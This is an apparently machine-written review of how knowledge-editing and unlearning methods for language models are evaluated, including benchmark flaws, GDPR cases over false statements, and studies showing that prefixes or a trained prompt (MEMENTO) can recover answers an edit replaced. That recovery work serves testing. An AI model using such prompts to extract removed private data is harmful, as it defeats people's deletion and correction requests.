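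Selecting facts the model gets wrong also introduces a bias, the reverse of the one that affects known-fact filters. The model in the earlier example knows 300 of 1,000 facts and guesses at the rest. If an evaluator keeps only the facts it misses in one wording, the set contains 15 facts that the model knows and 630 that it doesn't. In a new wording, the unchanged model gets about 77 of these 645 right, so an edit that does nothing would seem to have repaired 12% of the errors.

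HalluEditBench has this problem too. The unedited models scored zero on the original questions but above zero on the reworded and multiple-choice versions. Huang and colleagues properly account for this by reporting pre-edit scores for every question type. Their test sets still mix settled errors with guesses, so the efficacy score can't show whether an editor is better at replacing false beliefs or adding missing knowledge.

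### Answers that used to be true

Huang and colleagues illustrate a wrong answer with a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist after Jakub Pachocki took over the post. They call this a hallucination, although the answer was once correct. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that editing research should distinguish correcting an error from updating a fact that has changed. The old answer should disappear altogether after a correction, but after an update the model should still give it when someone asks about the past.

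Their benchmark, ATOKE, tests updates with chains of dated facts, such as the successive presidents of the United States. They drew about 170,000 chains from the database YAGO and started the edits from the most recent fact in each chain that GPT-J could recall. They dropped the chains from which GPT-J could recall no facts, leaving 8,820. They also added an invented future fact to each chain so that even newer models would have something to learn.

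Some of the questions give dates ("Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?"), while others use words such as "current" or "previous". The table shows accuracy on the dated questions after a single edit to GPT-J. Yin and colleagues propose a repair called METO, in which the editor writes both the old and the new fact into the model, with their dates.

| Editing method | New fact | Old fact | New fact with METO | Old fact with METO |
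|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5% | 1.7% | 83.3% | 30.1% |
| ROME | 99.99% | 2.4% | 99.95% | 20.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 2.2% | 86.4% | 30.3% |

ROME's edits are nearly perfect by the usual measure of efficacy, but the edited model can answer almost no questions about the fact the edit replaced. When Yin and colleagues made several edits in a row to the same chain, accuracy on all the earlier facts fell below 0.3%. METO recovers only part of the loss, and it lowers MEMIT's score on the new fact by 13 points.

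The results tables omit the unedited GPT-J, so the exact size of the loss is unclear. The model had recalled each old fact when Yin and colleagues built the chains, but it may have done worse on questions with dates. GPT-J is also an old model. Still, these editing methods optimise only the new answer, so there is little reason to expect them to preserve the old one.

An evaluator should therefore record whether each edit corrects an error or updates a fact that has changed. For an update, the test needs at least one question about the present and one about the period when the old answer was true. A text search that fails any output containing the old answer would reject "Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever", which a well-updated model might write.

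### When the right answer becomes "unknown"

Some events make an old answer false without supplying a new one. If Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan, we know his new club but not who will replace him as Inter Miami's captain. In ELKEN, Peng and colleagues' benchmark, the editor gives the model a description of an event instead of a triple, and the model has to work out the consequences. Of the 2,171 factual test questions about these consequences, 797 have "unknown" as their gold answer.

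The results below come from putting the event directly in the prompt, which was generally the best of the methods they tried.

| Model | Right when the answer is known | Right when it is "unknown" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 63.9% | 28.2% | 35.7 |
| TULU 2 | 76.5% | 44.2% | 32.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8% | 50.1% | 23.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 73.2% | 54.0% | 19.2 |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 63.6% | 16.3 |
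| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 67.8% | −7.8 |

These models are all out of date. Most were worse at dropping an answer than at replacing one, but GPT-3.5 was an exception. It may have been better at identifying which answers had lapsed, or it may have answered "unknown" more often regardless of the question. A model that always answers "unknown" would score 37% overall, getting only the "unknown" questions right. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator should report how often the model answers "unknown" when the answer is known.

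"Unknown" is an unusual gold answer because it depends on what the model has been told. Inter Miami would presumably appoint someone, and a model with access to the news could correctly name that person. The gold answer holds only if the event description is the latest information available, so the prompt should include that assumption. Peng and colleagues also scored these answers by exact match, which would mark "the club has not named a new captain" wrong. A judge instructed to accept any clear statement that the answer isn't available would be better.

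Peng and colleagues describe this as a form of deletion or unlearning. That description goes too far, because only the claim that Messi is captain now should be removed, and the model should still be able to say that he used to be captain.

### Deleting facts the model never learned

Unlearning research usually assumes that the model has learned everything in the forget set. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when it hasn't. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, and chose 20 authors as targets for deletion. For each target, they divided 15 of the 20 questions into three groups of five. Llama 2 7B learned two of the groups, along with everything about the other 180 authors, who formed the retain set. The deletion request covered one of the two learned groups, and the researchers could add the third group, whose facts the model had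 never seen.

They then ran gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to make the answers in the forget set less likely. One run deleted only the 100 learned facts in the request, while the other also included the 100 facts the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers.

| | Learned, deletion requested | Learned, not requested | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
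| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| After 60 steps, learned facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| After 60 steps, never-learned facts added | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Adding the never-learned facts barely changed how much the model forgot of the learned ones, but it did far more damage to the retain set. The middle column also shows that a request to delete some of what the model knew about an author did not delete the rest. The other facts declined about as much as facts about unrelated authors.

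Kim and colleagues explain the damage with gradients. The loss on a set of answers is high when the model gives them low probability, and its gradient g is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss fastest. Each step of gradient ascent moves the parameters by η × g, where η is a small step size and g is the gradient for the forget set. To a first approximation, the loss on the retain set then changes by

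η × ⟨g, r⟩,

where r is the retain set's own gradient and ⟨g, r⟩ is the inner product of the two, which is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. If half the forget set consists of learned facts and half of never-learned ones, g is the average of their two gradients, l and n, and the change becomes

η × (½⟨l, r⟩ + ½⟨n, r⟩).

Kim and colleagues measured both terms during unlearning and found that the second was much larger than the first. They interpret this to mean that the gradient of a learned fact targets something specific in the model, while a never-learned fact has no specific target, so trying to unlearn it affects everything else.

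A simpler explanation may be gradient length. The model initially gives the learned answers a probability of 0.995, so their loss is close to zero and their gradient is short. The never-learned answers are less likely, so their gradient is longer. A longer gradient produces a larger inner product even if it points no more towards the retain set. Under either explanation, the never-learned facts are responsible for the damage, but if length is the main cause, limiting the size of each update might prevent much of it.

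The experiment has a confound, since the second request is twice as large as the first. Both runs took 60 steps, so the larger request did not lead to more updates. If both also used the batch size of 16 that the paper gives for TOFU, each processed 960 items, going through the smaller set about ten times and the larger one about five. The second run also did not forget the requested facts more thoroughly. After 48 steps, their probability was 0.327 in the first run and 0.350 in the second, while the retain set's probability was 0.669 in the first and 0.435 in the second.

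200 different items may still do more harm than 100 repeated ones, whatever the model knew about them. The researchers could have tested this by adding 100 learned facts instead, since they had 100 available in the group that the request left out. They offer some indirect evidence from three forget sets that they built without the original training data.

| Forget set | Items | Share never learned | Rise in retain-set loss |
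|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that a model listed freely | 392 | 91% | 3.53 |
| Questions in the style of the RWKU benchmark | 4,000 | 68% | 0.31 |
| CONFS, the method Kim and colleagues propose | 300 | 54% | 0.11 |

The damage increases with the share of never-learned facts, not with the number of items. The three sets also differ in question style, so this comparison is weaker than a proper control, but set size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

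The practical harm may be smaller than it looks from the probabilities. The retain set scored 0.640 in the first run and 0.609 in the second on a measure of how much of the correct wording appeared in the model's written answers. The controlled experiment also tested only one old model and one unlearning method, gradient ascent, which has no term to protect the retain set. Other methods may harm it less.

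The result gives evaluators a reason to test what the model knows before unlearning begins and to exclude facts it doesn't know. The model may have hidden knowledge that a single answer doesn't reveal, so evaluators should sample many answers, try several wordings and turn reasoning on before dropping a sensitive item. Their report should then state how many of the facts the model was asked to unlearn it had learned, how many it hadn't, and how many it lost.

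### Which answers belong in the forget set

CONFS builds the forget set from what the model says. It gives the model a name, asks five times for everything the model remembers about that person, breaks the responses into triples, asks follow-up questions, and turns the results into questions with short answers. It then filters out answers that the model doesn't repeat. For each question, the model gives five more answers at random, and a small classifier estimates the probability, from c₁ to c₅, that each one contradicts the original. CONFS keeps the answer if

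(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅) ÷ 5 < 0.7.

On TOFU, the filter cut the forget set from 757 items to 300. The share of items that matched facts from the model's training rose from 23% to 43%, and the set still covered about 38% of those facts. These figures probably understate the quality of the set because the matching was strict. For example, the answer "Dhaka" did not count as a match for a training answer that gave an author's full name and his birthplace in Dhaka, Bangladesh.

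The threshold is lenient. An answer can pass the filter even if three of the five new ones flatly contradict it, since the average is then only about 0.6. The filter also uses one wording per question. It removes wild guesses, but an answer that passes isn't necessarily stable in the sense used here. A stricter threshold of 0.5 left 253 items, of which 46% matched, and covered 35% of the training facts.

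The filter doesn't check whether an answer is true. Kim and colleagues keep a wrong answer if it is stable, because "the model will still disclose it to a user". They add that unlearning changes what a model discloses, not which documents it was trained on, and that nobody can reliably trace an answer to its source without the training data.

This need not conflict with their warning about never-learned facts, even though a stable falsehood may not come from the training text either. The never-learned facts in their experiment were answers the model had no particular tendency to give. The model does give a stable wrong answer, often with high probability, so the answer's gradient should behave more like that of a learned fact. They didn't test this directly. If this is right, it is more useful to check before unlearning whether the model produces the answer than whether the answer is true,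 which matters only for choosing the remedy.

### False statements about people

Deletion is an odd way to fix a false statement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to make companies correct wrong data about them (Fortune, 2024). In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian authority after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, who turned out to be the campaigner Max Schrems. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

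The second complaint concerns a far more damaging statement, which ChatGPT made when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked it who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third, none of which had happened. In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian authority that this violated Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

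Neither case has a published decision in noyb's records, so what accuracy requires of a language model remains unsettled in both. The EDPB (2024), the board of European data-protection authorities, notes that OpenAI has had a single EU establishment since February 2024, which puts one lead authority in charge of its cross-border processing. That authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The page for the first complaint, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending with the Irish commission's complaint-handling unit in December 2025. Noyb's page for Holmen's complaint also lists it as pending, more than 18 months after filing, and was last updated in June 2025.

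The two cases call for different repairs. An edit could replace the wrong date of birth for Schrems with his real one. Holmen has no real conviction to replace the invented one, so the best outcome is that the model's output never mentions it except to deny it when a user asks. The remedy noyb requests combines both approaches by having OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results.

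Correcting a wrong answer can also be a mistake, even when a true answer exists. If a model repeats a wrong phone number for a private person, correcting it would reveal the right one. A stable wrong answer should therefore go in a test of editing, with the truth as the requested answer, only if the model ought to state that truth, and otherwise in the forget set.

A test should check both that the false statement is gone and what the model says instead. Kim and colleagues asked several unlearned models how one of TOFU's invented authors identifies in terms of gender. The correct answer was that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community. One model wrote that this was unclear, while another, unlearned with a version of CONFS that lacked the filter, made up a different answer. If the target were a false claim about a real person, unlearning could replace it with another falsehood. The results should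 count true answers, refusals, the original falsehood and new falsehoods separately.

The test should also include direct questions about the false claim. A model that has forgotten everything about Holmen might answer "I don't know" when asked whether he has a murder conviction. That answer would pass as forgetting, but only "no" would be good for Holmen, because "I don't know" leaves the suspicion in place.

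Web search can change a chatbot's answer while the model's parameters stay the same. ChatGPT no longer tells the false story about Holmen, and according to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's access to the internet. The falsehood might return whenever the model runs without search. Evaluators should test the system as people use it, then again with search turned off.

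## Scoring whether an edit took hold

If someone edits a model to give "Lusaka" as the capital of Namibia, *efficacy* measures whether the model now gives that answer, and *generalisation* measures whether it still does so when the question is worded differently. Many editing papers calculate both as Meng and colleagues did in the 2022 paper that introduced the editing method ROME.

### Two tests called efficacy

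Meng and colleagues used the name "efficacy" for two different tests. On zsRE, an edit succeeds if the requested answer is the most probable of all answers. On CounterFact, the requested answer only has to become more probable than the correct one. Let P′ stand for the edited model's probabilities, o* for the requested answer and oᶜ for the correct one. Then

efficacy score = share of edits for which P′(o*) > P′(oᶜ),

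efficacy magnitude = average of P′(o*) − P′(oᶜ).

The *paraphrase score* and *paraphrase magnitude* apply the same formulas to rewordings of the edited question, and they measure generalisation.

An edit can pass the CounterFact test even if the model never gives the requested answer. In an invented example, a model wrongly named Swakopmund as the capital of Namibia, and an editor tried to change its answer to "Lusaka".

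| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Swakopmund | 60% | 45% |
| Windhoek | 20% | 10% |
| Lusaka | 1% | 15% |
| All others together | 19% | 30% |

The edit passes under the CounterFact formula, which compares only the probabilities of the requested answer and the gold answer, because Lusaka is now 5 percentage points more probable than Windhoek. The same edit fails the zsRE test because the model's most probable answer is "Swakopmund" both before and after the edit. A known-fact filter would exclude this case, but even for a fact that passes the filter, the edit could make a third answer more probable than both the requested and gold answers.

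The magnitude gives some protection. If the requested answer leads the correct one by more than 50 points, it has over half of the total probability, so no third answer can beat it. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact edits, with magnitudes in percentage points:

| Editor | Efficacy score | Efficacy magnitude | Paraphrase score | Paraphrase magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | −4.8 | 24.7% | −5.0 |
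| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 98.8 | 87.9% | 46.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 91.5 | 48.7% | 28.9 |
| MEND | 99.1% | 70.9 | 65.4% | 12.2 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 97.9 | 96.4% | 62.7 |

ROME's average lead is 97.9 points, so at most about 4% of its edits can have a lead of 50 points or less, and nearly all its edits put the requested answer first. Its average lead on rewordings is 62.7 points, which would allow up to three quarters of them to have a lead of 50 points or less. MEND has a higher paraphrase score than constrained fine-tuning but a lower paraphrase magnitude, so the requested answer leads more often with MEND, though by less on average.

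The first row shows that, before any edit, GPT-2 XL already assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in 22% of cases, so an editor that did nothing would score 22%.

### Why CounterFact asks for false answers

CounterFact has 21,919 records. Meng and colleagues built each one from a true triple in ParaRel, a collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates for each relation. They drew a false object from the answers recorded for the same relation, for example a different city. Each record also holds a prompt for making the edit, two rewordings of that prompt, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, and openings for longer texts.

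"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests edits with false answers because true ones had made editing look easy. Hase and colleagues had observed in 2021 that the edits in the usual benchmarks were often to answers the model already considered likely. On zsRE, both fine-tuning and ROME scored above 99% for efficacy, so that score could not distinguish the two methods. False answers start with a low probability. They also make it clear that the edit caused the change, since a model that describes Pierre Curie as a physician after an edit is unlikely to have learned that from its training text.

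A perfect efficacy score on CounterFact means the model is wrong about every edited fact after the edits. The score may not predict how well the same editor would correct real errors. In Yang and colleagues' stricter test, editors did better on CounterFact than on questions the models had got wrong before editing, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

### Questions that depend on the edited fact

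Reworded prompts all test the same triple. If a model has absorbed the edit that puts Liberty Island in Scotland, its answers about ferries, weather and nearby sights should change too. Meng and colleagues looked for such changes in free-form text. After the Liberty Island edit, the ROME-edited model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, a Scottish lake that the edit had not mentioned. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to pick ROME's text than text from constrained fine-tuning as more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

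The same examples show edited models inventing other facts. A model edited to say that Microsoft had made the video game Sonic Drift 2 wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts with no basis in evidence. They also note that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark and its reverse need separate edits.

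MQuAKE's combined questions test consequences more directly. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. Zhong and colleagues made up to four false edits per chain and put three versions of each combined question to the model, counting the chain as correct if it answered any of them. These are the results for GPT-J:

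| Editor | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the combined question | Answers it after writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

MEMIT scored 7% under a generous scoring rule. GPT-J could combine even its original facts only 40.5% of the time, so the fair comparison is about 37% (0.913 × 40.5%) rather than 100%. MEMIT would have scored about 37% if GPT-J had combined the edited facts as easily as the original ones.

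The way ROME stores an edit suggests a reason. It treats one layer of the network as a lookup table, whose weights W turn an input vector k into an output vector. The input k represents the subject at the point where the model reads the last token of its name. ROME searches for an output v that makes the requested answer likely, then computes new weights Ŵ that satisfy

Ŵk = v

while disturbing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. The edit thus responds to the subject's name. One MQuAKE chain moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing, but the combined question asks only about the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator and never names the university, so nothing in the question triggers the edit. Writing out the steps puts the name into the text, and ROME's score rises to 19.9%.

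Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits covers other consequences of an edit. For example, if an edit gives someone a new sibling, that sibling should gain one too. They found that the editing methods of the time did not change related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. The models in both studies are old, and current ones usually reason in writing before they answer, which should help. But on HalluEditBench, most editing methods left models newer than GPT-J worse than before at questions that build on the edited fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* cites work from 2025 that attributes failures on multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, to overfitting.

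### What else would be true if the edit were

The right answers to such questions are less certain than the benchmarks make them look. The edit that makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* leaves his employer unchanged, so the expected answer to the combined question is "Beijing". But Watt died in 1819, so someone who learned on good authority that a James Watt had created *WALL-E* would conclude that this was a different man, who probably worked at Pixar. A model that reasoned this way would answer "Emeryville", and the benchmark would count the edit as a failure.

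A false edit changes one fact without specifying which other facts should change with it. For example, an edit that makes Lusaka the capital of Namibia leaves open whether Lusaka is now in Namibia or Namibia's capital is abroad, and whether Zambia needs a new capital.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats model editing as a kind of belief revision, and the difficulty as part of a decades-old debate among philosophers about how a rational agent should revise its beliefs. The conclusions an agent should draw from a new fact depend on everything else it believes and how firmly. Nobody can write those beliefs down for an ordinary language model, so nobody can work out which answers should change or by how much.

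To control the evidence in their test, they trained a small model on a semi-synthetic corpus made from Wikidata. They then calculated what an ideal Bayesian agent would believe after learning the edited fact. As an invented example, suppose a corpus describes 80 physicists, 4 of whom have a medical degree, and 20 medical researchers, 15 of whom have one. If a person's field is unknown, an ideal reasoner gives them a 19% chance of having a medical degree (19 of 100). After learning that the person works in medicine, the reasoner raises this to 75% (15 of 20). An edited model that outputs "medicine" but leaves the degree at 19% has missed a consequence of the edit, and one that moves it to 99% has raised the probability too much.

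Hase, Hofweber and colleagues found that their edits generalised poorly to related facts and left the model's beliefs inconsistent with one another. The correct probabilities are available only because the corpus is artificial and the model is small, so the result doesn't give an error rate for editing in general. But it shows that scoring a consequence as simply right or wrong can be too crude even when the evidence is fully known.

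For real models, an evaluator can test only the consequences that follow from an edit whatever else is assumed. For example, if an edit makes Lusaka the only capital of Namibia, then Windhoek is no longer the capital. Edits based on real changes avoid much of the problem of unsettled facts, because the other facts can be looked up. The second part of MQuAKE uses 1,868 questions about changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, such as a new prime minister.

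### Negated prompts and true-or-false statements

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* raises the more basic doubt that edits may only link a string to a name, without changing what the model holds to be true. The researchers tested nine editors on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After editing, they gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the plain one. The table shows how often Llama 3, edited with MEMIT, produced the requested word ("English" in the example).

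| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The negated prompts are weaker evidence than they look because the results omit the unedited model. Unedited language models often ignore "not", as GPT-2 XL did on some CounterFact prompts. If the unedited Llama 3 continues "is not" with "French" as often as the edited model continues it with the new answer, the edit has replaced one answer with another and left an existing problem with negation unchanged.

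The results for negated edits are harder to dismiss. An unedited model has little reason to name English as Darrieux's mother tongue, and an edit saying that it is *not* English should not provide one. Yet on CounterFact, all nine editors made Llama 3 give the requested word in 76 to 86% of such cases. Most of these editors derive from ROME and make their change at "Darrieux", where the model's representation cannot reflect a later "not" because the model processes text from left to right. Later layers do process the "not", but the editor optimises only for the output "English".

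On Wiki-Counterfact, all nine editors produced the requested word after a negated prompt in only 4 to 8% of cases with Llama 3, so the paper goes too far in concluding that every editor collapses on every dataset. Something about that dataset's prompts or answers must account for the difference, which the paper doesn't explain.

The second test presents the edit as a statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and prompts the model to label it true or false. On CounterFact, Llama 3 had efficacy scores of 96 to 98% but labeled only 46 to 77% of the statements true, depending on the editing method. Qwen's efficacy was 65 to 94%, and it labeled 27 to 37% of the statements true.

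The scoring makes these figures somewhat too low. The researchers left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those that went from true to false. Suppose a model calls 20 of 100 statements true before the edit, and afterwards calls 15 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80 true. Leaving out the 15 gives a score of 40 out of 85, or 47%, although the model now accepts 55% of all the statements and 50% of those it used to reject. The test also needs a second set of statements that should still be false after the edit, such as one that gives Darrieux's mother tongue as German, because otherwise a model that answers "true" to everything would get a perfect score.

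Even so, correcting the scoring would not eliminate a gap as large as Qwen's. Someone who relies on an edited model to check documents should test it on statements, regardless of its efficacy score.

### Prefixes that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one after a suitable prefix. They tried three prefixes, namely a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" These are the shares of CounterFact cases in which Llama 3 8B went back to the old answer:

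| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

All of these editors had efficacy scores of at least 94%. But the failure rates in this test don't describe edits in general, because Xie and colleagues edited the model with ROME, MEMIT and MEND separately and kept only the cases in which at least one of the three edited models returned to its old answer. For example, if 1,000 edits yielded 200 such cases and ROME failed on 110 of them, its failure rate would be 55% in the test but 11% overall. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the cases, so it might also have failed on some of the discarded ones. Estimating how often edits fail in general would require running the same test on a random sample of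 edits.

They also looked inside the model for the source of the old answer and found that certain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, promoted it in the last layers. Switching off the most prominent of these heads in Llama 3 after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. Xie and colleagues take these heads to contain the original knowledge. But all three prefixes are about the old answer and normally name it, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. Testing a prefix that names a third, equally wrong answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

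Xie and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of prefix cannot cover every context. They most need to compare edited facts with unedited ones. If a Wikipedia summary about another politician can also stop the model from giving a fact it learned in training, the edited fact is no more superficial than the unedited ones.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* tests 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B by giving the edited model a choice between its old answer and the requested one, sometimes with a third option for "uncertain". The paper calls it *surface compliance* when a model gives the requested answer to an open-ended question but doesn't choose it from the list.

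| Editor | Written answer matches exactly | Judge accepts written answer | Chooses requested answer from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit changed the model's written answers much more than its multiple-choice answers. According to the paper's text, models edited with these methods chose the requested answer less often than the unedited model did, but the paper's results by editing round, in the last column, put them slightly above it. AlphaEdit shows almost no gap between written and multiple-choice answers. However, models edited with AlphaEdit were among those that returned most often to the old answer in tests by Xie and colleagues, so an edit can do well in a multiple-choice test and badly after a misleading prefix.

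The row for the unedited model shows that it chose a different answer from its own in a third of cases, even though the researchers had kept only questions on which it held what they call a firm belief. Their check for firm belief was lenient, since they asked the question again with a passage that the model had written in support of its answer. By the test in the table, the answers AlphaEdit put into the model are at least as stable as the ones it had before.

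Added text changed the unedited model's answers just as easily. When the researchers included a passage supporting the requested answer, the model gave that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than the model edited with AlphaEdit did without a passage. If a single passage can change a model's original answer, we can't expect an edited answer to be more stable, which is a reason to interpret the results for misleading prefixes cautiously.

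The researchers also edited the same facts repeatedly. After the first round, they replaced the 1,000 answers with false ones, and then restored them. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the requested answer in 79.4% of cases after the first round but only 56.8% after the third, although both rounds asked for the same answers. The researchers attribute the drop to conflicting traces of the earlier edits. It could also come from general damage to the model, which had been through 3,000 edits by then. Editing 2,000 unrelated facts before repeating the first round would show which explanation is right. The main results come from one model and one dataset, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models.

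### Recovering the old answer with a learned prompt

Baser and colleagues tested whether an edited model still contains the old answers by searching for an input that would make it produce them. Their method, MEMENTO, keeps the edited weights fixed and trains a prefix of 16 vectors, which go before the question, where word representations would normally go. The training aims to make the old answer more likely, rank it above the new one, and bring the edited model's predictions closer to the unedited model's, while limiting the effect on unrelated text.

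Each prefix was trained on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested on 1,000 others, using three models and five editors whose efficacy ranged from 85 to 97%. On average, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80% of the test facts. A version made of ordinary tokens, which a user could paste into a chat window, restored it for 49%.

Of the four, this is the best evidence that edits leave the old information in place. One short prefix cannot contain the answers to 1,000 facts it was never trained on, so most of them must come from the edited model. It is also plausible that the old information survives, because these editors change only a small part of the network.

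The 80% still overstates how many facts came back, because the target is whatever the unedited model predicted, whether or not it was true. The study's judge rejected many of the unedited models' answers, so some of the restored predictions must have been errors or generic words. Others may have been guesses based on a name, which any model could repeat without having stored the fact. Scoring recovery only on facts that pass a known-fact filter with a check for shortcuts would remove most of these cases.

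MEMENTO also raised factual recall in unedited models, by 54% in relative terms. The prefix may work partly by helping the model recall facts in general, rather than by undoing anything specific to editing. Finding the prefix requires the unedited model and a list of old answers, which an outside user would rarely have. However, someone who found a text prompt could share it with others.

### Whether the old answer has to go

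Editing researchers can fairly reply that they never promised to erase anything. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to retrain them. They count an edit as more than a repeated string if it holds when the prompt is reworded and also changes related text, as the Liberty Island edit did. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* acknowledges that passing its own tests wouldn't prove an edit sound either.

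How much a surviving old answer matters depends on the reason for the edit. If the edit updated a fact that had changed, recovering the previous prime minister's name is not a fault unless the model presents him as the current one. If the edit corrected an error, the test should use prefixes that users are likely to write, including a question that assumes the old answer. If the edit was meant to remove someone's private data, it has failed if even one prompt recovers the data, however unnatural the prompt.

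In each case the evaluator should run the same prompts on unedited facts that the model learned in training, matched to the edited facts for how reliably the model answers the plain question. If a prefix overturns 40% of the edited facts and 35% of the unedited ones, most of the weakness comes from the model rather than the edit. If it overturns only 5% of the unedited facts, most of the weakness comes from the edit.

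## Scoring what an edit should leave unchanged

An edit can succeed and still change answers it should have left alone. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model also began to generate text describing another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine. Specificity, or locality, measures how well an edit avoids such side effects.

### Two scores based on gold answers

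zsRE pairs each edit with an unrelated question. One example from Liu and colleagues asks who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and the gold answer is "Hugo Weaving". The usual score is

specificity on zsRE = share of unrelated questions for which the edited model's top answer is the gold answer.

When Meng and colleagues tested seven editors on GPT-2 XL, this score stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. They concluded that the score was not a sensitive measure of damage, because its questions cover a huge range of facts, while side effects are most likely for subjects close to the edited one.

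CounterFact therefore asks about neighbouring subjects, for which the edited question has the same true answer. Millikan is a neighbour of Curie because both were physicists. If oᶜ is the correct answer they share and o* the requested answer, then

neighbourhood score = share of neighbouring prompts for which P′(oᶜ) > P′(o*).

This test reverses the inequality in the efficacy test, and it detects large side effects. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 78.1%. After editing, it scored 75.4% with ROME, 40.4% with fine-tuning and 37.9% with MEND.

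The neighbourhood score can only detect a shift towards the requested answer. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer. ROME left that description unchanged, and Meng and colleagues counted this in its favour. The score would not have shown that the description was unchanged, because it compares only "physics" with "medicine", and an edit that made the model call Millikan a botanist could get the same score.

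Some papers do not clearly distinguish the model's own answer from the gold answer. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduces oᶜ as the model's original output, then describes specificity as a preference for the correct fact. The original output matches the correct fact only if the model was right before the edit.

### Gold answers the model never gave

To find out how often the two differ, Liu and colleagues asked the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 specificity questions from each dataset. A judge model, GPT-5 nano, decided whether each answer matched the gold answer in meaning. They then scored the same model with the usual metrics. *Strict accuracy* requires the model to generate exactly the gold answer's tokens, while *token accuracy* is the share of those tokens that rank first under teacher forcing.

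| Dataset | Model's answer | Share of questions | Strict accuracy | Token accuracy | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Agrees with gold | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% | – |
| zsRE | Disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% | – |
| CounterFact | Agrees with gold | 51% | 35.7% | – | 97.6% |
| CounterFact | Disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | – | 81.2% |

On zsRE, strict accuracy is close to zero even when the model's answer is right, because a right answer can take many forms. Token accuracy is only three points lower on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right, so it is a poor measure of whether the model knows the answer.

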